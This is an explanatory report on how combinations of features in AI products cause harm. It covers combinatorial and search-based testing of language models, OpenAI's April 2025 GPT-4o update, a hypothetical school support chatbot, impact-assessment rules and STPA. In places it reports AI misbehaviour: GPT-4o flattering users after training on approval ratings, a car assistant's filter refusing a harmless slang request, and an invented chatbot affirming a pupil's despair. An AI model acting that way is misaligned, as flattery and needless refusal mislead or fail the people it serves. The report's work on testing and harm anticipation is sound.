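
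Reviewers have much less to test if a harm depends on only two or three features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and each pair has four settings (off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on), for a total of 760. The 1,140 triples have eight settings each, for a total of 9,120. A single test covers 190 of the 760 pair settings, because every configuration contains one setting of each pair.

### Covering every pair with eight tests

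A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for every pair of features at least once. Larger arrays cover groups of three or more features in the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an array of five tests for four features, shown here with invented feature names.

| Test | Memory | Voice | Web search | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
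| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of settings. Trying every configuration would take 16 tests, but covering every pair takes at least five.

The array's five tests cover every on/off combination of any two features. Every feature is off in the first test and on in exactly three of the other four. Any two features must be on together at least once, because three plus three is more than four. No two features are on in the same three tests, so each must also be on at least once without the other.

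The same construction covers twenty features with eight tests. Every feature is off in the first test and on in four of the other seven. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so eight tests are enough for up to 35 features. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives the general formula, in which N tests can cover every pair of at most

k = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

on/off features. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven tests reach only 15 features, so twenty features need the eighth.

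An array for pairs can miss a harm that needs three settings at once. In the table, web search is never on while memory and voice are both off, so these tests would miss a fault that appears only in that combination. Covering triples takes more tests, but far fewer than trying every configuration. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 configurations, and *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide published by NIST, shows 13 tests that cover every triple.

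Testing every combination of values within every group of t features takes a number of tests roughly proportional to v^t × log n, where n is the number of features and v is the number of values each can take. The number of tests therefore grows slowly as features are added, but much faster as the number of values or the group size increases. With twenty features of ten values each, covering every group of four might take 20,000 tests.

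### How many conditions a software failure needs

Testing small groups makes sense only if most failures depend on few conditions. NIST researchers began to study this in 1999 and found that nobody had looked at how often failures involve more than two conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) brought together the early results. The 2010 guide added more, including the network security figures below. The table gives the percentage of failures that testers could trigger with a given number of conditions or fewer.

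| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The medical figures come from 109 recalls of devices with faulty software. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault required four conditions to occur together. No failure in the browser and server study required more than six conditions. The true maximum may be lower, because the researchers made cautious assumptions when a bug report was unclear.

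NIST drew the interaction rule from this pattern. Under the rule, one or two factors trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. Testing pairs of factors is therefore a good start but not enough for critical software, where it may miss 10% to 40% or more of the bugs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance, but notes that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

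The data probably make failures look somewhat simpler than they are. The medical study covered 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, but only 109 of the records had enough detail to count the conditions. A failure with many interacting causes is harder to describe, so the missing cases may well have been more complex.

The rule has a plausible explanation, though. A program behaves differently under different conditions mostly because a programmer wrote a branch, such as "if the pressure is low and the volume is high, do this". Kuhn and colleagues report that of 7,685 such conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on one or two. Few failures will depend on five variables at once if programmers rarely write code that does.

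### Does the rule hold for AI products?

That reason does not apply to a language model, because nobody wrote code branches for most of its behaviour, and any part of a prompt can affect any part of the reply.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) looked for combined failures in four models that answer questions about photographs. They took 1,500 questions and made 20 altered versions of each photograph, using five kinds of change, such as blur or noise, at four strengths. They also made 20 altered versions of each question's wording, with changes such as typing errors or stray capitals, and tried all 400 combinations of the two. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred and when only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both changes were made together.

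The researchers then kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. For the two newest models, 29% and 26% of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes, but fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. The second figure is much lower because each question faced 400 combinations, and many questions failed under only a few. A company that looked only at the average would see a success rate above 99%.

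Covering arrays did poorly in Wan and Wang's study, which described each combination by four factors: the kind and strength of the change to the photograph, and the kind and strength of the change to the text. Arrays of 25 tests covered every pair of values but found only 53% of the vulnerable questions for one model and 57% for the other. Choosing 25 combinations at random found about 43% for each model, and starting with the strongest changes found 65% and 68%. The best method that used no results from the model being tested was to try the combinations that had most often caused problems for other models, which found 80%.

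The arrays missed so much because a failure often needed a particular kind and strength of change to both the photograph and the question, which makes four factors. But a tester could also describe the same failure with two factors, one version of the photograph and one version of the question. Covering every pair would then take all 400 tests. The number of factors depends partly on how testers divide up the inputs, so they cannot apply the interaction rule to an AI product until they settle on a division, and there may be no natural one. Passing 25 tests with one question also reveals little about how the product will handle another, and users can ask anything.

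These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail less often. But the failures were mostly real, since about 90% of the failed tests for the two newest models failed again when the researchers repeated them.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and a fourth colleague, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers tested image and text classifiers with one or two changes at a time, then trained a simple model on the results. It predicted accuracy under three or four changes with an error of less than 7%. This doesn't contradict Wan and Wang, because the model predicts average accuracy over many inputs, not which inputs fail. An error of several per cent is too large for the estimate to help with a harm that affects 20 in 10,000 users.

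Tests can also miss rare harms because AI products behave probabilistically. In the invented product with features A and B, 20 in 10,000 users with both features came to harm. If each test run stands for one such user, a single run has a 99.8% chance of showing no harm. A tester would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm. Repeating each test in an eight-test array 1,500 times would take 12,000 runs, and a single harmful result would still not show that the combination had caused it.

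Users and institutions are even harder to put in an array. Kuhn and colleagues limited their claim to software whose inputs have a few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A long conversation with a chatbot is such a sequence. A tester can switch memory off, but cannot set a user to "has not slept for two nights" or a benefits office to "too busy to check". Testers tend to hold these conditions at safe values without deciding to. If Uber had tested every setting of its software with an alert engineer at the wheel, it would still not have tested the combination that killed Elaine Herzberg.

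### Searching for failures

When there are too many combinations to cover, a tester can use the results of early tests to decide what to try next. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models and car assistants, including a system from BMW, where most of the researchers work. They described each request by its style (such as politeness or slang), content (such as the kind of restaurant) and flaws (such as missing words). Eight features with five values each make more than 390,000 combinations, and testing them all at five seconds per test would take over 20 days.

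The search starts with 20 random combinations of features. A language model turns each one into a request, the product answers, and a second language model scores the answer. The search keeps the combinations that led to the worst answers, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and tests the new combinations. It repeats this for two or three hours. The search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the methods it was compared with, and up to 4.3 times as many. Combinatorial testing, which here meant covering groups of four features, did about as well as picking requests at random.

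Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues later ran more than a million tests on 18 pairings of a product with a model (*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, 2026). They added a version of the search that also rewards requests unlike those that have already caused failures. The table gives the average number of failures found in two hours for four of the products, all running GPT-4o.

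| Product | Guided search | Guided search with variety | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given unsafe requests | 216 | 114 | 79 | 77 |
| Open-source navigation | 47 | 42 | 22 | 22 |
| BMW navigation | 152 | 134 | 97 | 103 |
| Open-source car controls | 82 | 43 | 61 | 19 |

The car controls are an exception that helps explain the other results. Across the three models tested on that product, combinatorial testing found between 1.6 and 3.2 times as many failures as random testing. Requests there concern windows, lights and seat heaters with a few settings each, which is much closer to the software in NIST's data than an open conversation is. The older method therefore still seems worth using for the parts of an AI product that have a few fixed settings.

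Guided search has its own weaknesses. On BMW's prototype for car controls with GPT-5, the search with variety found about 29 failures, compared with 36 for combinatorial testing and 32 for random testing. A method can also find many failures but few kinds of failure. To measure this, the researchers grouped similar failures and compared equal-sized samples from each method. Ordinary guided search reached 72% of the groups on average, because it keeps returning to areas where it has already found failures. Random testing and the search with variety each reached 78%. A reviewer worried about an unknown harm may do better with a method that finds more kinds of failure than with one that finds the most failures.

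Some of the failures were themselves caused by interactions. In one, a user asked the car to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", and the assistant refused to answer. The researchers think a safety filter probably classified the slang as a threat. Both the filter and the slang are harmless in most conversations.

All these methods need a way to tell failure from success, which Kuhn and colleagues call the oracle problem. In ordinary software, a crash is easy to detect. Sorokin and colleagues used an AI judge and measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if the judge catches every real failure and raises no false alarms. The judge scored 0.79 on safety, 0.71 on navigation and 0.96 on car controls. Guided search depends especially on the judge because it moves towards whatever the judge scores badly. If the judge's instructions don't count flattery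 as a fault, the search won't be guided towards it. The experiments also used single requests, so they don't show how well the search would find harms that build up over a long conversation.

### What OpenAI's reviewers had in front of them

OpenAI tested and reviewed the merged model for its April 2025 GPT-4o update before release. Reviewers therefore had the harmful combination in front of them, but OpenAI still released the update.

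In OpenAI's review, standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality gave generally good results. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include that work.

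The trial with users was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI's measures in such trials include users' thumbs ratings, the same signal that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably score well on them. A good result on a measure used in training is much less reassuring than one from an independent test.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these staff reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their unease against the good test results and users' approval, and chose to release the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

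Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In that account, managers went ahead because users of the new version came back more often. OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound vague, and The Decoder's account is second-hand. Both accounts agree on what matters most for reviewers, that people noticed something wrong and the company gave more weight to its metrics.

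The review rules made this likely. Failing a safety test could stop a release, but OpenAI had no comparably formal process for problems with personality or tone. Reviewers find it hard to defend a vague sense that something is off against a chart, even if the chart measures the wrong thing. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality and tone problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers.

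A new test is not enough by itself. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy but asks what the tests would have shown. Someone would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much and whether a bad score outweighed several good ones.

### Unforeseeable harms and ignored warnings

The GPT-4o case gives some support both to Perrow's view that some combinations are unforeseeable and to Kroll and colleagues' view that organisations ignore known risks. There is no sign that anyone predicted how the changes to the reward signals would combine, but many people at OpenAI knew that a chatbot could become sycophantic.

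Reviewers can often detect a harm if they know what kind to look for, even if they don't know what would cause it. A test that measures flattery in the finished model would detect it whether it came from the thumbs ratings, the memory feature or a combination nobody had imagined. This avoids the combinatorial explosion, because there are far fewer serious harms worth testing for than ways to cause them. It fails only for harms that nobody has thought to look for. For example, few reviewers would have thought to test whether ChatGPT mentioned goblins too often before it started doing so.

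It is less clear that OpenAI should have trusted its testers' unease. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, 10 of them harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about 8 of the harmful ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the real ones.) When the company has to decide whether to release an update, only 8 of the 26 warnings, or 31%, are right. Someone who later investigates the 10 failures will find that the testers warned about 8 of them, and may conclude that the company ignores its experts. Still, a 31% chance of harm seems ample reason to delay an update to a product with 500 million weekly users, since a delay does so little harm.

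People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups that a particular outcome had happened, and he varied the outcome between groups. These readers generally rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than other readers did. In a further experiment, readers who had been told an outcome could not ignore it even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

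Hindsight bias also affects judgements of blame. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of participants thought that a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. Other participants learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Warning people about the bias made no significant difference.

Anyone who reads about the GPT-4o update today is in the position of the second group, and so were the experts who commented at the time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, saying that training on thumbs-up ratings at all is risky. Lowe may well be right, but he said this after OpenAI had explained what went wrong, so his comment cannot show that the danger was obvious beforehand.

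Documents written before the outcome are much better evidence, because hindsight cannot have influenced them. One example is the senior lawyer's 2017 memo in the Dutch benefits scandal. Companies could create similar evidence by asking testers to write down, before each release, what they think might go wrong and how likely it is. If they kept all the predictions, including those that didn't come true, they would eventually learn how much weight to give testers' concerns.

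## How a reviewer can map the path from feature to harm

A written prediction of harm is easier to check if it gives the steps by which the harm would happen. "This chatbot could hurt lonely pupils" gives colleagues little to test. If the prediction sets out each step, an engineer can check one of them and a counsellor another. A review team can build such a map in six steps:

1. List the product's features, the people who use it or feel its effects, and the institutions around it.
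2. Write each link in the chain as "X makes Y more likely when Z".
3. Mark any harm that needs several conditions at once, and any effect that returns to its own cause.
4. Record the evidence for each link, even if the entry is "none".
5. Find the links that somebody could cut.
6. Name the person or organisation that can make each cut.

The words "when Z" are the most important part of step 2. Without them, a map of the telephone network would show that call forwarding makes forbidden calls more likely, but not that this happens only when screening ignores the final destination.

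For step 1, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) provides a useful checklist of what the components around a language model can do: add information (a search tool), change the model's behaviour (a system prompt), bring in facts about the user (memory), block something (a safety filter) or change how the answer looks (a formatting rule). The number of components on the list depends on who writes it. An outside auditor may see a moderation service as a single component, while the staff who run it see a model, several filters and a queue of cases for human review.

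### A school support chatbot

Suppose a company sells schools a chatbot that pupils can talk to about their worries. It remembers earlier conversations and sends each pupil a reminder every morning. The company tunes it on pupils' ratings of its replies. The software gives every message a distress score from 0 to 100 and alerts the school's counsellor when a single message scores 80 or more. The counsellor works Monday to Friday.

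One Friday evening, a pupil finds out that some friends have made plans without them.

| Time | What the pupil writes | Distress score | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | My friends left me out | 42 | Sympathises and stores the complaint |
| Saturday 10:00 | They still haven't replied | 48 | Has sent a reminder, and now asks about the friends |
| Saturday 22:00 | They never liked me | 57 | Agrees that they have behaved badly |
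| Sunday 11:00 | Nobody at school likes me | 64 | Has sent another reminder, and now recalls the whole story |
| Sunday 23:00 | I can't face going back | 74 | Sympathises again |

No message reaches 80, so the counsellor finds an empty inbox on Monday, and the pupil stays at home. Every feature works as its designers intended, and a reviewer reading any single reply might well pass it.

The team's map of this weekend could have six links.

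| | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuning on ratings makes agreeable replies more likely when pupils prefer agreement to a challenge | Votes by adult chatbot users; nothing on these pupils |
| 2 | Memory makes the chatbot more likely to return to a bleak view when it has stored that view without anything to correct it | Tests of memory systems with invented users |
| 3 | Reminders make another chat more likely when the pupil is alone | None |
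| 4 | Repeated agreement makes a slow decline more likely when nobody offers the pupil another view | Weak; no study has shown the full loop |
| 5 | Scoring messages singly makes a missing alert more likely when distress rises in small steps | The alert's settings |
| 6 | Weekday hours make a late answer more likely when the decline starts after Friday afternoon | The counsellor's timetable |

Links 1 to 4 are hypotheses about how pupils and the chatbot affect each other, and testing them properly could take months. The team should probably start with links 5 and 6, which the company and the school could confirm in a few minutes. Those two links matter even if the chatbot did no damage, because a pupil who would have got worse anyway still gets no answer until Monday.

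Suppose the company adds a second alert for any pupil whose score rises by 20 points within 48 hours. The rise from 42 to 64 would trigger it at 11:00 on Sunday, twelve hours before the last message, but the alert would sit in the counsellor's inbox until Monday. If the school instead puts someone on duty at weekends and the company keeps the old alert, the person on duty would not receive an alert.

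| | Counsellor on weekdays only | Someone on duty at weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for single messages | No alert, no answer | No alert, no answer |
| Alert for rising scores as well | Alert unread until Monday | Answer on Sunday |

If the team ran the counterfactual test on one change at a time, it would therefore find that neither change alone gets this pupil an answer on Sunday, and it might drop both. When either of two faults can block the same safeguard, as under an "or" in an engineer's fault tree, the team has to test the repairs together.

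The repair can also start a new chain. In a school with 1,000 pupils, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of them each weekend produces 10 false alarms, and the person on duty may begin to skim the alerts. Neumann and Singh describe the opposite of the school's failure, using a hypothetical chatbot that a company gives its employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the case as a crisis, and the employee becomes the subject of a formal report over a moment of stress. An alert that takes past conversations into account can miss fewer cases and still do harm, so the new rule needs its own entry in the map.

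### Who can cut which link

*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) distinguishes people who decide about a risk, people who benefit from it and people exposed to it. One person can have several of these roles. People who are exposed but have no say depend on those who decide, and Douglas et al. think this dependence is itself an ethical problem.

In the school example, the company decides about ratings, memory, reminders and alerts, and the school decides about the counsellor's hours. Both benefit, and many pupils may too, but the pupil in distress bears nearly all the risk and has almost no say in these decisions. The pupil could switch off the reminders, but a plan that relied on this would repeat Uber's mistake of leaving the last safeguard to the person least likely to manage it.

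The company and the school each control one of the two changes that work only as a pair. The company may not know the counsellor's hours, and the school may not know that the alert ignores trends. Knowledge of the hazard was split in the same way at the hospital that changed its blood test. Step 6 therefore has to end with someone named as responsible for each cut and, in this case, an agreement between the company and the school.

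### What the drawing methods show and hide

The simplest way to draw a map is with a futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn devised in the early 1970s. A group writes a change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and their consequences in further rings. If the change is "pupils can talk to a chatbot at weekends", the group might write "pupils phone friends less" in the first ring and "friendships weaken" in the second.

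A wheel is quick and helps people think past the immediate effect. But each consequence is normally linked to a single cause, so the missing alert and the absent counsellor would end up on separate branches, and the wheel wouldn't show that they block the same safeguard. Loops don't fit naturally either, because the lines run outwards.

Future Ripples is a workshop method that builds on the wheel. Participants collect small signs of change, turn them into a "what if" question, and map first-, second- and third-order consequences. They then place the consequences on a graph of likelihood against impact and propose actions. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the method to study devices that send or replay a touch, such as a hug. The 24 participants in its three workshops were six potential users, six professionals from fields such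 as law, psychology and dance, and twelve researchers who work on touch technology.

The opening question strongly affected the discussion. One group's question was about a future without hospitals, and its discussion drifted so far from touch that the organisers had to rewrite the question. The mixed professionals talked mostly about consent, governance and control over one's body, while the touch researchers gave opportunities and threats roughly equal attention. Wu and colleagues accept that they can't attribute this difference to the participants alone, since the workshops also used different questions and timings.

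The researchers also noticed that participants who joined consequences with yarn discussed the connections for longer than those who drew lines on a screen. Yarn can run between branches, which partly makes up for the wheel's main weakness. The study could not measure whether any of the consequences were likely.

Causal loop diagrams handle feedback better. The team writes down quantities that can rise or fall and joins them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means it moves in the opposite direction. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces a change, while a loop with an odd number dampens it.

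In the school, loneliness increases use of the chatbot (+), chatbot use may reduce time with friends (−), and time with friends normally reduces loneliness (−). Two minus signs make this a reinforcing loop. In a second, dampening loop, distress increases alerts (+), alerts increase talks with the counsellor (+), and talks reduce distress (−).

On paper, the second loop looks like a safeguard against the first. At the weekend it doesn't operate, and on any day it responds only to single messages that score 80 or more. Ordinary arrows have no place for such conditions, and they don't give the size or speed of an effect either. A team can fix part of this by writing the "when" beside each arrow. (The control structures in STPA, a method of hazard analysis, deal more directly with who is supposed to act and what they know.)

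### Stories written by language models

A scenario is a short story about how a product might affect people. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) explains that scenario writers aim for plausible futures and do not try to predict which one will happen. Scenarios are good for showing how features lead to harm from the point of view of the person harmed, and language models can now write them in bulk.

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used a model to write three pairs of stories for each of 50 possible effects of generative AI on the news media. The researchers then checked whether the stories showed the intended effects. They discarded 33 pairs, which were all the pairs for 11 of the effects, and human raters judged the remaining 117. A team that skips this check could leave effects out of its map without noticing, because stories on the wrong subject read just as smoothly.

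*ECHO* (2025) describes a more systematic approach, in which a model writes a story for every combination of bias type and group of people. People and models then choose the harms they see in each story. With 8 types of bias and 10 groups, this would give 80 stories. But each story contains only one bias and one group, so this approach wouldn't reveal a harm that needs two features at once. For the school, a reviewer could instead ask for stories that combine two links from the map, such as slowly rising distress and an absent counsellor.

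Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, review evidence that language models reproduce averages and norms fairly well but tend to caricature particular groups, especially marginalised ones. These are often the groups for whom reviewers most need to anticipate harm, so a model's story about a disabled or newly arrived pupil needs checking by somebody who knows what such a pupil's life is like.

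### How well people foresee harms

Without help, many technologists make little effort to anticipate harm. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers at North American universities. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already encountered such consequences in their own research, but none looked for them proactively. Most had no method for doing so, and academic careers rewarded fast publication.

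Some of the researchers also assumed that good intentions made harm unlikely. Others relied on their university's ethics board, although US rules require those boards to consider the people in a study and not the later effects on society. A company that relies on a privacy or security review to anticipate harm could make the same mistake.

Examples of past harms seem to help reviewers anticipate new ones. In *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) asked nine researchers who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality to list undesirable consequences of their technology. They listed an average of 6.11 from memory, 3.88 more after searching the internet, and then another 7.00 after browsing a catalogue of harms taken from technology magazines. The catalogue also widened the range of subjects. One researcher, who had published more than five papers on social media and mental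 health, listed mainly health problems before seeing entries on privacy, the economy and free speech in the catalogue.

Everyone used the three methods in the same order, which probably put the catalogue at a disadvantage because people had already used up their easy ideas by the time they reached it. But picking a known harm from a list is much easier than working out a new one, and harms from combinations of features are often new.

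*Farsight* (2024) reports a better-controlled study of 42 people at Google who build AI applications. Each listed possible harms of an e-mail summariser, then practised on another product with one of three aids, and finally listed harms of an article summariser without any aid. The full Farsight tool shows news of past incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which users can edit. People who used it listed an average of 2.42 more harms than before. Those who used a simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who used a written guide combining two existing resources listed 0.14 fewer.

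Before they had any aid, most participants started by considering how the software could fail. A reviewer who does this will miss the school's problem, because it doesn't involve a failure. After using the full tool, more participants considered harms that lead to other harms or that occur when a feature works as expected, such as pupils using a good summariser to cheat.

Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the extra harms no more likely or severe, on average, than the earlier ones, but they barely agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study is good evidence that practice with examples produces longer lists, but it can't show whether the lists were better, because the raters agreed so little about which harms were likely or severe.

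The most recent of these tools, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), ranks 2,034 past AI incidents by their relevance to a new product. For a digital wallet, for example, it recommended a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. Twenty-one students and researchers drew up a risk plan, then revised it after using RiskLens. They rated the revised version higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. The study had no control group, and they might have rated a second attempt higher even without RiskLens.

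RiskLens could help with step 4, since a similar incident shows that a link is possible, though not how often it occurs. It is less suited to finding combinations, because its ranking formula gives no extra weight to characteristics that occur together. The formula adds a fixed amount for each characteristic that the product and the incident share, such as the type of technology or the field of use, plus an amount for similar wording.

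People outside the industry may think of different harms first. In the *Particip-AI* (2024) survey, members of the public most often described the harms of misuse or unintended effects as social and psychological (35.3%), followed by economic (32.5%). When they considered an AI system that performed badly, they most often described economic harm (33.6%). The Google staff were considering different products, so the studies aren't directly comparable. Still, pupils could tell the review team when they feel loneliest and what they do with a reminder, which an engineer would have to guess.

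None of these studies checked whether the harms people foresaw later happened. A stronger test would give teams a description of a product as it stood before a known accident, recruit people who hadn't heard of the accident, and count how many maps contained the chain that led to it. It would also count the false chains, because a team that lists every possible chain will always include the right one.

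### When to stop, and what to check first

One objection to this method is that the map never ends. If each entry in a futures wheel leads to four more consequences, the first four rings contain 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 entries. Investigating them all could delay a release indefinitely, and if the team only listed them, readers could easily miss the counsellor's timetable.

The team can work backwards from a few serious harms, asking what would have to be true just before each, and keep only the links that lie on a path to one of them. It can also stop following a branch when nobody can explain how the next step would happen, when nobody on the list could change anything further along, or when the branch depends on a link that the team has firmly decided to cut. The map is probably large enough when several new people with different jobs look at it and add nothing. Some harms will still lie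 outside it. The team should reopen the map whenever a feature, a group of users or a staff timetable changes.

Ranking comes next, and Barnett and colleagues offer a method that a review team could adapt. They rate a story from 1 to 5 for severity and for reach, meaning how many people the harm affects. A model then rewrites the story as if certain measures were in place, and they rate it again. The benefit is

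0.65 × (fall in severity) + 0.35 × (fall in reach)

They exclude sets of measures whose story scores below 3 out of 5 for plausibility. They chose the weights themselves, and gave severity the largest because earlier work on ranking risks did so.

Suppose the school's weekend story scores 4.5 for severity and 2 for reach. Switching off weekend reminders lowers these scores to 4.1 and 1.8, a benefit of 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.33. In this story, neither the new alert nor weekend cover has any benefit alone, so a team that ranked measures individually would choose only to switch off the reminders. Together, the new alert and weekend cover lower the scores to 2.5 and 1.5, a benefit of 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 1.475, more than four times the benefit of switching off reminders.

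Barnett and colleagues avoid this problem by rating whole sets of measures. Their list of 31 measures against political manipulation allows more than 2 billion sets, so they use a program that repeatedly recombines the most promising sets. A school considering six possible cuts could discuss all 15 pairs in an afternoon.

The full method also subtracts the cost of the measures and adds a score for how much the public wants them. When the researchers gave equal weight to benefit, cost and public support, the program chose a few cheap and popular measures. When they put benefit first, it chose many more. A team should therefore agree on its weights before it sees the results. In this study, the ratings came from a language model adjusted to match the public's earlier ratings. They reflect how harmful a story seems to readers, which may differ from the harm a measure would prevent.

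When the evidence for a link is thin, the team can ask whether more evidence would change what it does. A randomised trial of the reminders is worth running if the company would switch them off after a bad result. If the company has already decided to switch them off at weekends, the money would be better spent on the alert.

### What impact assessment rules ask for

The international standard on this subject is ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives organisations that develop, provide or use AI guidance on how and when to assess a system's effects on individuals and societies, and how to document the results. The process in the final draft includes choosing the timing and scope, allocating responsibilities, setting thresholds for sensitive uses, and performing and analysing the assessment. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC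 42005:2025* (2025), also has a classification of harms and benefits and a template to fill in.

Guidance can't require anyone to examine interactions, and none of those process headings mentions them. A team could easily include interactions under scope or analysis, where the school's six links would fit. But it could also work through a list of harms one at a time and never compare the alert with the timetable.

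The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment is a legal duty, under Article 27 of the AI Act. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to organisations that use AI to assess people's credit or price their life and health insurance. Before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, they must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
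- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

Article 27 does not explicitly require anyone to examine how features interact, but it does require most of the facts a reviewer needs to find an interaction. A school filling in the form might write "every day" under frequency and "the counsellor receives alerts" under human oversight. Both answers would be true, but a reviewer who compared them would see that the system is used on Sundays, when the counsellor is not at work to see the alerts.

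The school might not have to fill in the form. The educational uses in Annex III are deciding on admission, evaluating learning, choosing a level of education and watching for cheating in tests. A chatbot that pupils talk to about their worries doesn't clearly belong to any of these, even though its failures could be more serious than a wrong mark.

The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The new date for the uses in Annex III, and so for this assessment, is 2 December 2027.

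## How STPA finds unsafe interactions, step by step

A school can truthfully write "the counsellor receives alerts" under human oversight even if that oversight wouldn't work. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out whether it would work before anyone is harmed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for complex engineered systems such as aircraft, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in a handbook that later adaptations to AI follow.

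### Safety as a matter of control

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Older models trace an accident back through a chain of failures. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within certain limits, called safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A broken part can violate a constraint, but so can parts that all work as designed.

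Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company near the coast of Washington state. To prevent theft, it fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the devices, and the cars could not drive off at the other end. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Traditional hazard analysis splits a system into parts, studies each one and combines the results. This works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if no feedback loops connect them. Otherwise, it can miss hazards like the one involving the anti-theft device, which would have passed any test in a car park.

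A 2012 landing accident in Moscow illustrates the terms that analysts use. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software locks them until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the reversers locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

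- A controller is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that makes decisions to achieve a goal. Here the controllers were the pilots and the software.
- A controlled process is whatever the controller acts on, such as the engines and reversers.
- A control action is a command, such as the pilots' demand for more power.
- Feedback is information that comes back to the controller, such as the signal from the weight switches.
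- A process model is the controller's picture of what it controls. In the software's process model the aircraft was still flying, and in the pilots' the reversers were open.

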